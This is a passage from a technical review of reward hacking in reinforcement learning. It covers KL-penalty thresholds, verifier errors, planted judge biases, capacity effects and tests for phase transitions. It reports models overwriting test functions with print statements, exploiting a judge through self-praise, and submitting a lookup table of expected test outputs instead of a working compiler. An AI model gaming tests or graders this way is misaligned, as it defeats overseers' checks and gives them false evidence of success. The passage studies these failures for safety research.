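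The formula applies directly to methods that leave rewards in their original units, such as Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation (*Multi-Reward Hacking*, 2026). Ordinary GRPO does divide, which changes the size of the penalty relative to the reward. If ordinary differences in quality give the rewards in a group a standard deviation of 0.25, a penalty of 0.05 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.0125 on undivided rewards. The midpoint in the example then drops from 0.645 to 0.386, and the width from 0.22 to 0.055.

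### A short run has its own threshold

Most training stops long before the policy reaches its optimum. Under the logistic growth law, the log-odds of the exploit rise by η(αb − c) per step, or ηT(αb − c) after T steps. This is the same expression as before, with 1/(ηT) in place of β. In this model, stopping after T steps therefore has exactly the same effect as a KL penalty, which fits what Gao and colleagues found, that the penalty works like early stopping.

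In the example above, with no penalty and a learning rate of η = 0.05, the run behaves after 200 steps as if β were 0.1, with a midpoint near 0.99 and a width of 0.44. After 2,000 steps, the midpoint is 0.37 and the width is 0.044. A bonus that looks harmless in a short pilot run can therefore produce heavy hacking in a longer one, because the threshold gets lower, and also sharper, as training continues.

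The final hack rate depends on the gap differently under the other growth laws. In the plain policy-gradient law, the gap and the number of steps matter only through their product. An exploit that starts at a rate of 0.16% rises from 10% to 90% in 4% of the time it needs to reach 50%. In a run of fixed length, a 4% increase in the gap is therefore enough to raise the final rate from 10% to 90%. Under the GRPO law with large groups and no other differences in reward, only the sign of the gap matters, so the final hack rate jumps when that sign changes.

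### Error rates are a poor measure of strength

Designers seldom know the bonus an exploit earns, so they tend to judge a checker by its error rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze GRPO with a checker that accepts correct answers at a rate TPR and wrong ones at a rate FPR, regardless of what the answers contain. With J = TPR − FPR, the probability p of a wrong answer changes as

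dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. The two outcomes exchange stability at J = 0, which makes this a real bifurcation. Away from zero, errors change only the speed of learning. Training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors gave the predicted pattern: accuracy improved for positive J and deteriorated for negative J.

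J is negative only if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) were too lenient, but their J was still well above zero, and the experiments found no growth of wrongly accepted answers in any of three model families.

This is reassuring only for errors that the model can't learn to trigger. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of the starting model's wrong answers, so that J = 0.98. If the accepted wrong answers share a pattern, an answer with that pattern passes every time, while an honest attempt passes only as often as the model can solve the problem.

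*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested errors of this kind on sums of decimal numbers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with it but mostly kept doing the arithmetic, and their true accuracy leveled off below that of clean training. When the accepted word was "python", they wrote code-like text with invented output, and accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the right one, and by about step 50 it accepted almost every wrong answer the models gave. Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. One lopsided pattern of errors around the right answer caused a collapse, while its symmetric version caused only a plateau despite having a higher error rate. The checker's average error rate on the starting model's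 answers is therefore a poor proxy for α.

### Planted biases in CHERRL

The CHERRL environment measures strength more directly. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and medical questions from HealthBench. Separate copies of Qwen3.5-27B gave the clean score and checked for the planted bias, which added α to the reward. The biases favored particular words, a blessing-like tone, self-praise or a fixed three-part format. At α = 0.5, six of the eight combinations of bias and task set led to hacking.

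| Task set | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | – |
| HealthBench | Format | none | – |

The same bonus thus produced onsets 410 steps apart, and in two cases no onset. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploits in those two cases were too rare for the model to find in the time available. For the others, they explain the timing with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a successful answer shows the biased feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, over the first 60 steps. If the ratio is above 1, the feature is more common in successful answers, so training on the honest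 part of the reward promotes it too. If the ratio is below 1, that training works against the feature, much as a larger c would.

Across the six runs, lower ratios mostly go with later onsets, although the run with the highest ratio had only the third-earliest onset. The appendix contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that this relationship holds at every bonus. In the runs with α = 0.3, the word bias on HealthBench had a lower ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), yet its onset came 183 steps earlier. The same reversal occurs at α = 1.0, and at all three bonuses if one computes the ratio from the first 30 steps.

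Self-praise was the last exploit to set in on both task sets, but it did the most damage. The HealthBench score was 47.4 after training without a planted bias, 44.4 with the word bias, 43.2 with the tone bias and 36.1 with self-praise.

### Raising the bonus

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with other bonuses for two of the combinations. They recorded the onset and the steps at which the shortcut reached certain shares of the high-scoring answers.

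| Run | α | Onset | Share reaches 20% | Later mark | Steps between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, words | 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 60% at 168 | 29 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 60% at 111 | 18 |
| HealthBench, words | 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 60% at 100 | 20 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 316 | 171 | 30% at 311 | 140 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.5 | 301 | 171 | 30% at 311 | 140 |
| VerInstruct, format | 1.0 | 262 | 169 | 30% at 312 | 143 |

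A larger bonus made the onset earlier in both cases, but growth after onset barely changed. For the word bias, doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 did not change the time taken to rise from 20% to 60%.

The earlier onset for the format bias may not reflect any change in behavior, since the shortcut reached 20% and 30% at almost the same steps whatever the bonus. The definition of onset could produce the shift by itself. It relies on the gap between proxy and clean reward, which is α times the share of answers that receive the bonus. If Wang and colleagues kept the same thresholds for every bonus, reaching the lowest one, 0.08, requires 27% of answers to receive the bonus at α = 0.3 but only 8% at α = 1.0. For the word bias, the shortcut itself spread sooner, so at least part of that shift is probably real. But the count includes only answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99. A bonus of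 1.0 lifts any biased answer above 0.99, which could make the shortcut look more common than at lower bonuses.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation offers one reason why the bonus would matter more before onset than after it. Ignore c, and suppose that ordinary differences in quality give clean rewards a standard deviation of 0.2. In large groups, the push toward the exploit is proportional to

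α / √(0.2² + α²p(1 − p)).

While the exploit is rare, a bonus of 1.0 pushes the policy toward it 3.3 times as hard as a bonus of 0.3. At a hack rate of 40%, the ratio falls to 1.6 because the bonus now causes most of the spread in rewards that the formula divides by. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism to explain its finding that GRPO was the most consistently stable of three algorithms under an extreme flawed reward.

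Wang and colleagues instead point to how hard the biased text is to write. When they asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in at least 95% of attempts for words, tone and self-praise but only 66% for the format. This explains why the format bias spread slowly. It may also explain why a larger bonus did not speed that bias up at all, since dividing by the spread would still leave a ratio of about 1.7 at a hack rate of 25%. Each row of the table is a single run, so differences of a few steps mean little.

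### Competition from honest reward

The gap αb − c can also change with what honest work earns. In its experiments with planted keywords, Prime Intellect kept the hidden reward for the word "silver" the same and varied how the visible writing task was scored.

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward | Steps to 50% hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
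| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking spread fastest where the model couldn't improve its visible reward, either because the task was too hard or because it was already earning the maximum. Prime Intellect also tried banning the letter "v", which encouraged the hack even though it made "silver" a violation. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the ban kept the visible reward low and left the hidden word as the easiest way to earn more.

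The company explains these results as competition for a limited amount of learning signal per step. Plain policy gradient has no such limit, because the gradient of a sum of two rewards is the sum of their gradients, so an active visible reward takes nothing away from the hidden one. Competition requires something that controls the overall size of the update, such as GRPO's division, a filter on rollouts with zero advantage or certain optimizers. With division, when the visible reward is flat, the hidden word is the only source of spread and determines the whole update. That fits the three fastest rows, but it doesn't explain why the seven-check version held out longer than the full set, whose visible reward had more room to improve.

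Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the competition for a checker that gives hacks and correct answers the same reward of 1. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers. Under exact gradient ascent, this share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0,

where s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in weight space that most increase the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers. The first term, which they call leakage, is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones favors hacks even more. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacking can feed on itself.

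Two simple cases show that whether a rare exploit grows depends on the model's ability to learn the task. If hacks, correct answers and rejected answers each have their own logit, leakage is −1 and the second term is 2q. The hacked share then grows only if hacks already make up more than half of accepted answers, so a rare exploit's share shrinks. Now suppose the model can change how often it hacks but not how often its honest attempts succeed. Anything that makes correct answers more likely then makes failed attempts more likely to the same degree, so leakage is zero and the hacked share grows however rare the exploit is.

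True reward can keep rising after the hacked share of accepted answers starts to grow. If acceptance rises from 50% to 52% while the hacked share goes from 20% to 22%, the share of all answers that are correct rises from 40% to 40.6%. If the hacked share goes to 24% instead, the share of correct answers falls to 39.5%.

*From Rebound to Remedy* describes runs in which the balance tips twice. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let them overwrite the test function. For roughly the first 10 steps, in many rollouts the models replaced the tests with checks that their own programs failed. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models went back to honest attempts, most of which also failed. From around step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements, which can't fail, and this hack came to dominate. The pattern appeared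 with all five random seeds for both models.

The strength of a misspecification depends partly on the model's skill at exploiting it. The scoring stayed fixed during these runs, with a rigged test worth 3 points, but at first the models seldom managed to collect them. If a share h of rigging attempts passes and a share s of honest attempts does, the exploit's average advantage is 3(h − s). A clumsy rewrite can make the advantage negative, while a print statement brings h close to 1.

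Wu and Tang also varied how much the models learned from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. Wu and Tang then capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and made the second wave of hacking start earlier. The cap weakens only the learning from correct programs and leaves their reward unchanged, so this is good evidence that honest learning holds back the exploit.

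They suggest that the honest attempts led to the better hack by teaching the models what a passable output looks like. A simpler possibility is that the print-statement version was present at a very low rate from early on and kept growing, as any rare exploit might. Counting it separately from the failed rewrites, starting at the first step, would help decide between the two explanations.

### A slope that looks like a jump

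The effect of strength looks more or less abrupt depending on when one measures it. In the HealthBench runs with the word bias, the shortcut share at step 100 was below 20% at α = 0.3, between 20% and 40% at α = 0.5, and about 60% at α = 1.0. By step 170, all three runs had passed 60%, so measuring then would have shown little effect of strength.

Over the range that CHERRL covers, the exploit starts gradually earlier as the bonus gets stronger. In theory, jumps occur when there is no KL penalty, either at a tie between two corners or at J = 0. A penalty turns the jump between corners into a slope, but the experiments on language models don't yet show how steep that slope is. The model learned the exploit at all three bonus values in the CHERRL sweep, so all three probably lie above the point where the model switches to hacking. Wu and Tang flipped the outcome for one model, but between only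 two levels of difficulty.

If the effective β is around 0.005, the whole switch happens within a range of about 0.02 in α. Measuring its slope would require testing several bonuses inside that range, with repeated runs at each, trained until the hack rate stops changing.

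## Model capacity and optimization pressure

Optimizing a flawed reward harder, with a larger network, a longer run or more samples to choose from, can change the outcome even if the reward stays the same. Two papers from 2022 give opposite impressions of how that change happens. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that behavior sometimes shifts suddenly as agents become more capable, and their paper is the source of the claim that hacking arrives by phase transition. Gao and colleagues found that the change follows curves smooth enough to describe with two constants.

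### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan and colleagues trained RL agents under nine proxy rewards and scored each agent on a known true reward. Some proxies included the right goals but weighted them incorrectly. Others replaced a goal with a different quantity meant to capture it, and one measured the right quantity over only part of a road. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop came with a sharp change in behavior.

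| Simulation | What the agent controls | Proxies | True reward fell | Sharp shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Self-driving cars among human drivers | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 policy | Severity of social-distancing rules | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood glucose | Insulin doses for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | A plane flying over a river | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four sharp shifts come from the traffic simulator and the fourth from one other simulator, so the evidence is less varied than nine proxies might suggest.

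Pan and colleagues varied capability in four ways. They changed the width and depth of the networks and the length of training. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. In the COVID-19 simulation, they changed how much of the population gets tested, which determines how well the agent can observe the epidemic. Longer training raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward. Finer acceleration steps lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same, and more testing also tended to lower the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy. In these last two cases, monitoring only the proxy reward would not have revealed the problem.

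The merging example from the first section, where the proxy reward is average speed, shows how a larger network can learn a different kind of policy. Suppose there are 40 cars, 8 of them on the ramp (the numbers are invented). If the ramp cars merge normally, everyone slows to 15 meters per second. If a self-driving car blocks the ramp, 32 cars drive at 25 meters per second and the other 8 stand still and never arrive. The average is then 20, so blocking the ramp earns a higher proxy reward than merging normally.

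Now suppose that merging slowly gives an average of 12, lower than either merging normally or blocking, because cars on the main road have to brake for the slow ones. An agent then can't get from merging to blocking by slowing the ramp cars a little at a time, since its proxy reward would fall first, so it either switches directly to blocking or keeps merging.

### Polynomaly

Such shifts make it risky to judge a large agent by the behavior of smaller ones, so Pan and colleagues proposed checking each new policy directly. In their benchmark, Polynomaly, a detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one and must classify the unknown one's behavior as aberrant or not. The baseline detectors measure the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, and take either the average or the range of those distances.

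The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen aberrant policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Subtask | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, part of the road | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
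| Merging traffic, speed for commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one subtask. On the ramp blockade, both averages do little better than guessing, plausibly because the two policies differ enormously at a few moments and hardly at all otherwise, so averaging obscures the difference.

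The benchmark also seems small. The bottleneck scores of 88.9% and 74.1% match 24 and 20 correctly ranked pairs out of 27, so a single pair could change a score by almost 4 points. Polynomaly tests finished policies, whereas a detector used during training would compare the model with an earlier checkpoint. Honest learning also moves a model away from its earlier checkpoints, so the detector could mistake it for reward hacking.

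### A smooth curve with a definite peak

Gao and colleagues worked with language models and a learned reward. A fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters played the role of the true reward and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The true reward gained through RL followed the formula from the first section, R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the slope is zero at d* = exp(α/β − 1). The second derivative, −β/d, is negative everywhere, so this is the only peak, and its height is βd*. Writing x for d/d* removes both constants:

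R(d)/R(d*) = x(1 − log x).

Every run that fits the formula therefore has the same shape. It reaches 85% of its maximum gain at half the peak distance, then loses 2% of that gain by 1.2 times the peak distance, 39% by twice the distance, and all of it by e (about 2.7) times the distance. The turning point is exact, but nothing abrupt happens there. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps, and the same fractions apply to training time. An alarm that sounds 20% too late does very little harm in this setting. The same delay would do much more harm if the policy had switched to blocking the ramp.

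The constants also change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. For RL, α could be held constant across sizes, while β fell steadily as the proxy got larger. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β move it a lot. If α/β is 3, a 10% reduction in β puts the peak 40% further out.

The fits are better evidence for a smooth hump than for this particular formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. Gao and colleagues used a quadratic in d for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. With a quadratic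 in d, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance, compared with 2.7 times for the original formula.

How far one can safely optimize also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Gao and colleagues saw almost no learning in reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whatever their size, but found no clean law for larger amounts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

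σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of m normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't bring any more true reward. Ten times as much data raises that limit by only about 2.3. The square-root-logarithmic law fitted their experiments with an R² of 97% to 99%. The bound implies that the gain stops growing, though not that true reward must then fall.

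Policy size, the closest match to Pan and colleagues' main variable, made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly identical. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization. However, they tested only two sizes, and they warned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively, which they thought might bring "phase changes that break the trends". Models have since begun to manipulate proxies actively, for example by rewriting their own tests.

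### How often the true reward can turn

If the true reward always had a single peak as optimization increased, a confirmed decline would be a reliable signal to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that the true reward changes direction at most once for methods that select among sampled answers, provided they meet two conditions. When optimization increases, the ratio of the new density to the old one must increase with the proxy score, which shifts probability toward higher scores. The rate at which the log-density changes with the optimization setting must also increase with the score. Best-of-n sampling meets both conditions. The theorem allows the true reward to rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

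The published statement covers any bounded, nonnegative true reward, which is too broad. Rank answers by their proxy score, and suppose the true reward is 1 between the 40th and 60th percentiles and again between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. The best of n answers falls below a given percentile u with probability uⁿ, so the expected true reward is

f(n) = 0.6ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ.

This gives 0.21 for n = 1 and 0.22 for n = 2. The value then falls to 0.09 at n = 8, rises to 0.70 near n = 255, and falls again to 0.05 by n = 3,000.

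For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. That assumption is natural when the proxy is accurate except at the highest scores, as in the paper's synthetic experiment, but less so when several exploits earn different scores or when a model has to get past a crude hack to reach a good solution. The paper's method for locating the peak, HedgeTune, also needs true-reward scores for a sample of answers, so it can't replace a signal that training already has.

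An inaccurate proxy doesn't have to produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong without changing the ranking of answers, so selecting harder on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

### Could the metric create the jump?

In the best-known objection to sudden shifts with scale, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score outputs. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a task needs L correct tokens in a row, its accuracy is about p^L. With L = 20, raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 and then to 0.97 raises accuracy from 0.1% to 12% and then to 54%, so a steady improvement per token looks like a sudden gain in ability.

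"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger, but counting wrong digits in the same outputs gave a smooth curve. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In the BIG-Bench collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labeled emergent appeared under one of two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

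Part of this objection applies to the traffic result. Commute time is distance divided by speed, so it grows without bound as speed approaches zero. If larger networks had driven the ramp cars more slowly, at 10, 5, 2 and 1 meter per second, the time to cover 200 meters would have risen from 20 seconds to 40, 100 and 200. The true reward would have dropped sharply even though the behavior changed gradually.

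The larger networks stopped the cars altogether, a change in the policy's behavior that is visible without a threshold. Plotting ramp speed against network size would show how sudden the change was, because speed is a continuous measure.

The formula p^L is relevant to language model exploits because training rewards only completed hacks, so it responds to the all-or-nothing measure. Suppose a hack takes ten steps, such as finding the test file, editing it and getting the edit to run, and each succeeds independently with probability s. When s rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of completing the hack rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. This increase shortens the time to a 50% hack rate by a factor of about 25 under the plain growth law, and roughly halves it under the logistic law. In a run of fixed length, the weaker model could finish with almost no hacking while the stronger one hacks in almost every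 attempt.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the related reply that the nonlinear metric is often the one people care about, and that researchers may find the smooth alternative only after they have seen the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues' point is still useful for forecasting exploits, because researchers who measure the success rate of each step in small models could see the hack coming while the rate of completed hacks is still zero.

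Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two exam benchmarks starts to improve only once the pre-training loss falls below a certain level. This threshold remains when one scores the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases.

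### One run per size

Even a real difference between two trained models of different sizes doesn't show that size caused it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) trained small transformers on addition, with hundreds of random seeds at each size, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, successes and failures, with few runs in between. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

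They found the same split in a language model. After they reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained the model with 80 seeds, some runs relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others didn't. With the same data, the 1.5-billion-parameter version almost always relearned how to answer them.

For the traffic agents, this suggests that the chance of discovering the blockade might rise gradually with network size, even though each trained agent either blocks the ramp or doesn't. Suppose the chance is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five sizes, with one run at each. A plot of the results would have a 57% probability of showing a single clean switch from merging to blocking, although the underlying chance rises in a straight line. Reliably telling a 30% chance from a 70% one takes more than 20 runs at each size, far more than most scaling studies can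 run.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues did find one abrupt change. No model with fewer than three layers succeeded with any seed, but several runs succeeded at three layers. Models had to be much larger before most runs succeeded. If exploits follow the same pattern, hacking could first appear at a much smaller size than a plot of typical runs would suggest, and a developer who trains one model per size would probably miss it.

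### Do more capable models hack more?

Experiments from 2026 have produced conflicting results on how model capacity affects reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues report a threshold-like pattern in their coding environment. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended training with a hack rate of 8%, while base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families reached 45% to 50%. The larger models are about five times the size of the smaller one, so these results give little evidence of how sharp the threshold is.

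*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that model size made almost no difference to the rate of reward hacking. The study trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using a weak AI verifier to grade medical answers criterion by criterion, and had a stronger panel check each newly credited criterion. At every size, the panel rejected about 39% of the newly credited criteria at the first checkpoint, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The larger models still earned higher overall scores from the panel.

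Stronger models appeared to reward hack less in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 programming projects ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Coding agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. The reward hacking gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. Every model came close to a perfect visible score, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a general exam, had smaller gaps.

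That trend is partly arithmetic. When every model passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap nearly equals the share of hidden tests failed, so models that are worse at programming have larger gaps whether or not they exploit anything. Manual inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Such a program is unfinished work that the visible tests didn't catch, and it wouldn't qualify as hacking under most of the definitions in the first section.

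One of the rare exploits shows that selection pressure alone can favor a hack over a real solution. The agent Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It produced a real one, with 7,900 lines of code, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In the same run, it also produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the expected outputs of the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever candidate had the highest visible score, so it chose the table. That single choice lowered the true score from 43% to zero without changing any weights.

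For every tenfold increase in a project's code size, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Further training can also raise the rate of hacking without any change in model size. According to the summary in *SpecBench*, Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that RL post-training raised exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9%.

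Much of the disagreement depends on whether honest work can earn as much proxy reward as the exploit. In SpecBench it can, because each project comes with a reference program that passes every visible and hidden test, so a sufficiently capable agent has no need to cheat. In the traffic simulation, the blockade earns more proxy reward than any honest way of merging, so a more capable agent only gets better at finding it. Wahi notes more generally that a larger set of possible policies can't reduce the worst hacking available, but that this doesn't determine what training will find.

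When an exploit and a correct solution earn the same reward, a more capable model succeeds more often at both, and the one with the higher success rate becomes more common. Suppose an attempted exploit works 10%, 50% and 90% of the time in three models of increasing size.

| Tasks | Honest success rate | Exploit's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40%, 80%, 98% | −30, −30, −8 |
| Medium | 20%, 45%, 70% | −10, +5, +20 |
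| Hard | 2%, 5%, 20% | +8, +45, +70 |

The same three models would avoid hacking on the easy tasks, while on the hard tasks, larger models would learn to hack faster. On the medium tasks, the middle model would be the smallest to adopt hacking. With long enough training, this would look like a capability threshold, even though success rates on the exploit and the honest task both rise smoothly. A developer could predict where the two rates cross by testing small models on the exploit and the honest task separately and extrapolating the results.

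## Sudden shifts in reinforcement learning and tests for a true transition

Researchers often call a sudden change during training a phase transition. In physics, the term means a change in the overall state of a large system when a control parameter passes a critical value, as when water freezes once its temperature drops far enough. Physicists track the change with an order parameter, a number that differs between the two states, such as density. For reward hacking, the hack rate is a natural order parameter, and the control parameter could be misspecification strength, model size or the KL penalty.

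A sudden rise over training time is only weak evidence of a transition, because training time can't be held fixed the way temperature can. A physicist can keep a sample at −1°C until it settles, but a run moves past step 150 as soon as it trains further. Stronger tests need separate runs at different fixed settings.

### Four properties of a transition

| Property | Example from physics | Equivalent in training |
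|---|---|---|
| Sharpening with size | The change happens within a narrower range of temperatures in a larger sample | The hack rate switches within a narrower range of bonuses in a larger model or with larger batches |
| Two stable behaviors | Liquid water and ice can both persist at the same temperature | An honest model and a hacking model both persist under the same reward |
| Hysteresis | Pure water can cool well below 0°C before it freezes, but ice melts at 0°C | Hacking starts at one bonus on the way up and stops at a lower one on the way down |
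| Growing fluctuations | A fluid near its critical point turns cloudy because its density varies over long distances | The hack rate varies more between batches or repeated runs as the setting nears the switch |

A transition doesn't have to show all four. Freezing is a first-order transition, so the order parameter jumps, two states can coexist, and hysteresis is common. Heated iron loses its magnetism in a continuous transition, which has no jump or hysteresis, but its fluctuations grow near the critical temperature. Finding hysteresis in reward hacking would be good evidence for a real jump, but a continuous transition would still be possible without it.

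A finite system never changes state at one exact temperature, so the test for both kinds of transition is whether the change gets sharper as the system grows. The two-behavior model with a KL penalty fails this test because the width of its switch, about 4.4β/b, doesn't depend on the number of parameters or rollouts. Its switch can still be very steep, so steepness alone is weak evidence of a transition.

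*Phase-Transitional Scaling* applies this vocabulary to the abilities of language models. It fits an S-shaped curve with a threshold and a sharpness to each of 12 abilities, and it reports support for that shape in 47 of 48 comparisons. Logistic growth also produces an S-shaped curve without any transition, so the good fit is weak evidence of one. The finding that curves from different architectures coincide after rescaling is more informative. But the paper attributes the curves' sharpness mainly to training dynamics, whereas the test from physics requires sharpness to increase with size.

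### How averaging and thresholds mislead

Suppose five runs each switch from no hacking to constant hacking in a single step, at steps 100, 140, 180, 220 and 260. Their mean hack rate takes 160 steps to climb from 20% to 100%, although no individual run has a hack rate between 0% and 100%.

Thresholds cause the opposite error. Suppose an AI judge scores answers from 0 to 100 for how well they match human values, and the experimenter counts answers scoring below 30 as misaligned. In a sixth run, the average score falls steadily from 40 to 20, and individual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 3.

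| Step | Mean hack rate of the five abrupt runs | Average score in the gradual run | Answers counted as misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 40 | 0% |
| 140 | 40% | 35 | 5% |
| 180 | 60% | 30 | 50% |
| 220 | 80% | 25 | 95% |
| 260 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

Between steps 140 and 220, the misalignment rate jumps from 5% to 95%, although the average score falls by only 10 points. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the choice of metric can create the same kind of distortion in comparisons across model sizes, making a gradual change look sudden.

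Plotting every run separately avoids the averaging problem. Aligning the runs at onset before averaging also helps, but the average can then show a small jump at onset even if every run rose smoothly, because the first reading above a threshold is more likely than most to be high by chance. To address the threshold problem, experimenters can plot the raw scores alongside the rate.

### Strategy stages in hide-and-seek

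OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) is probably the best-known example of stages in RL. Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when they were all out of sight, the seekers earned one when they could see any hider, and neither team earned anything for using objects.

The agents went through six stages. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million to learn to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then took about 10 million to start locking the ramps away. At around 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it over to the shelter, which exploited a quirk of the simulated physics. The hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

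These shifts differ from a bifurcation under a fixed reward, because each team's strategy changes which behaviors lead to reward for the other. Ramps are no use to seekers until the hiders build shelters. Ramp defense appeared after a short wait and box surfing after a very long one, which fits the earlier account of discovery, in which progress depends on how often the agents stumble on a useful behavior.

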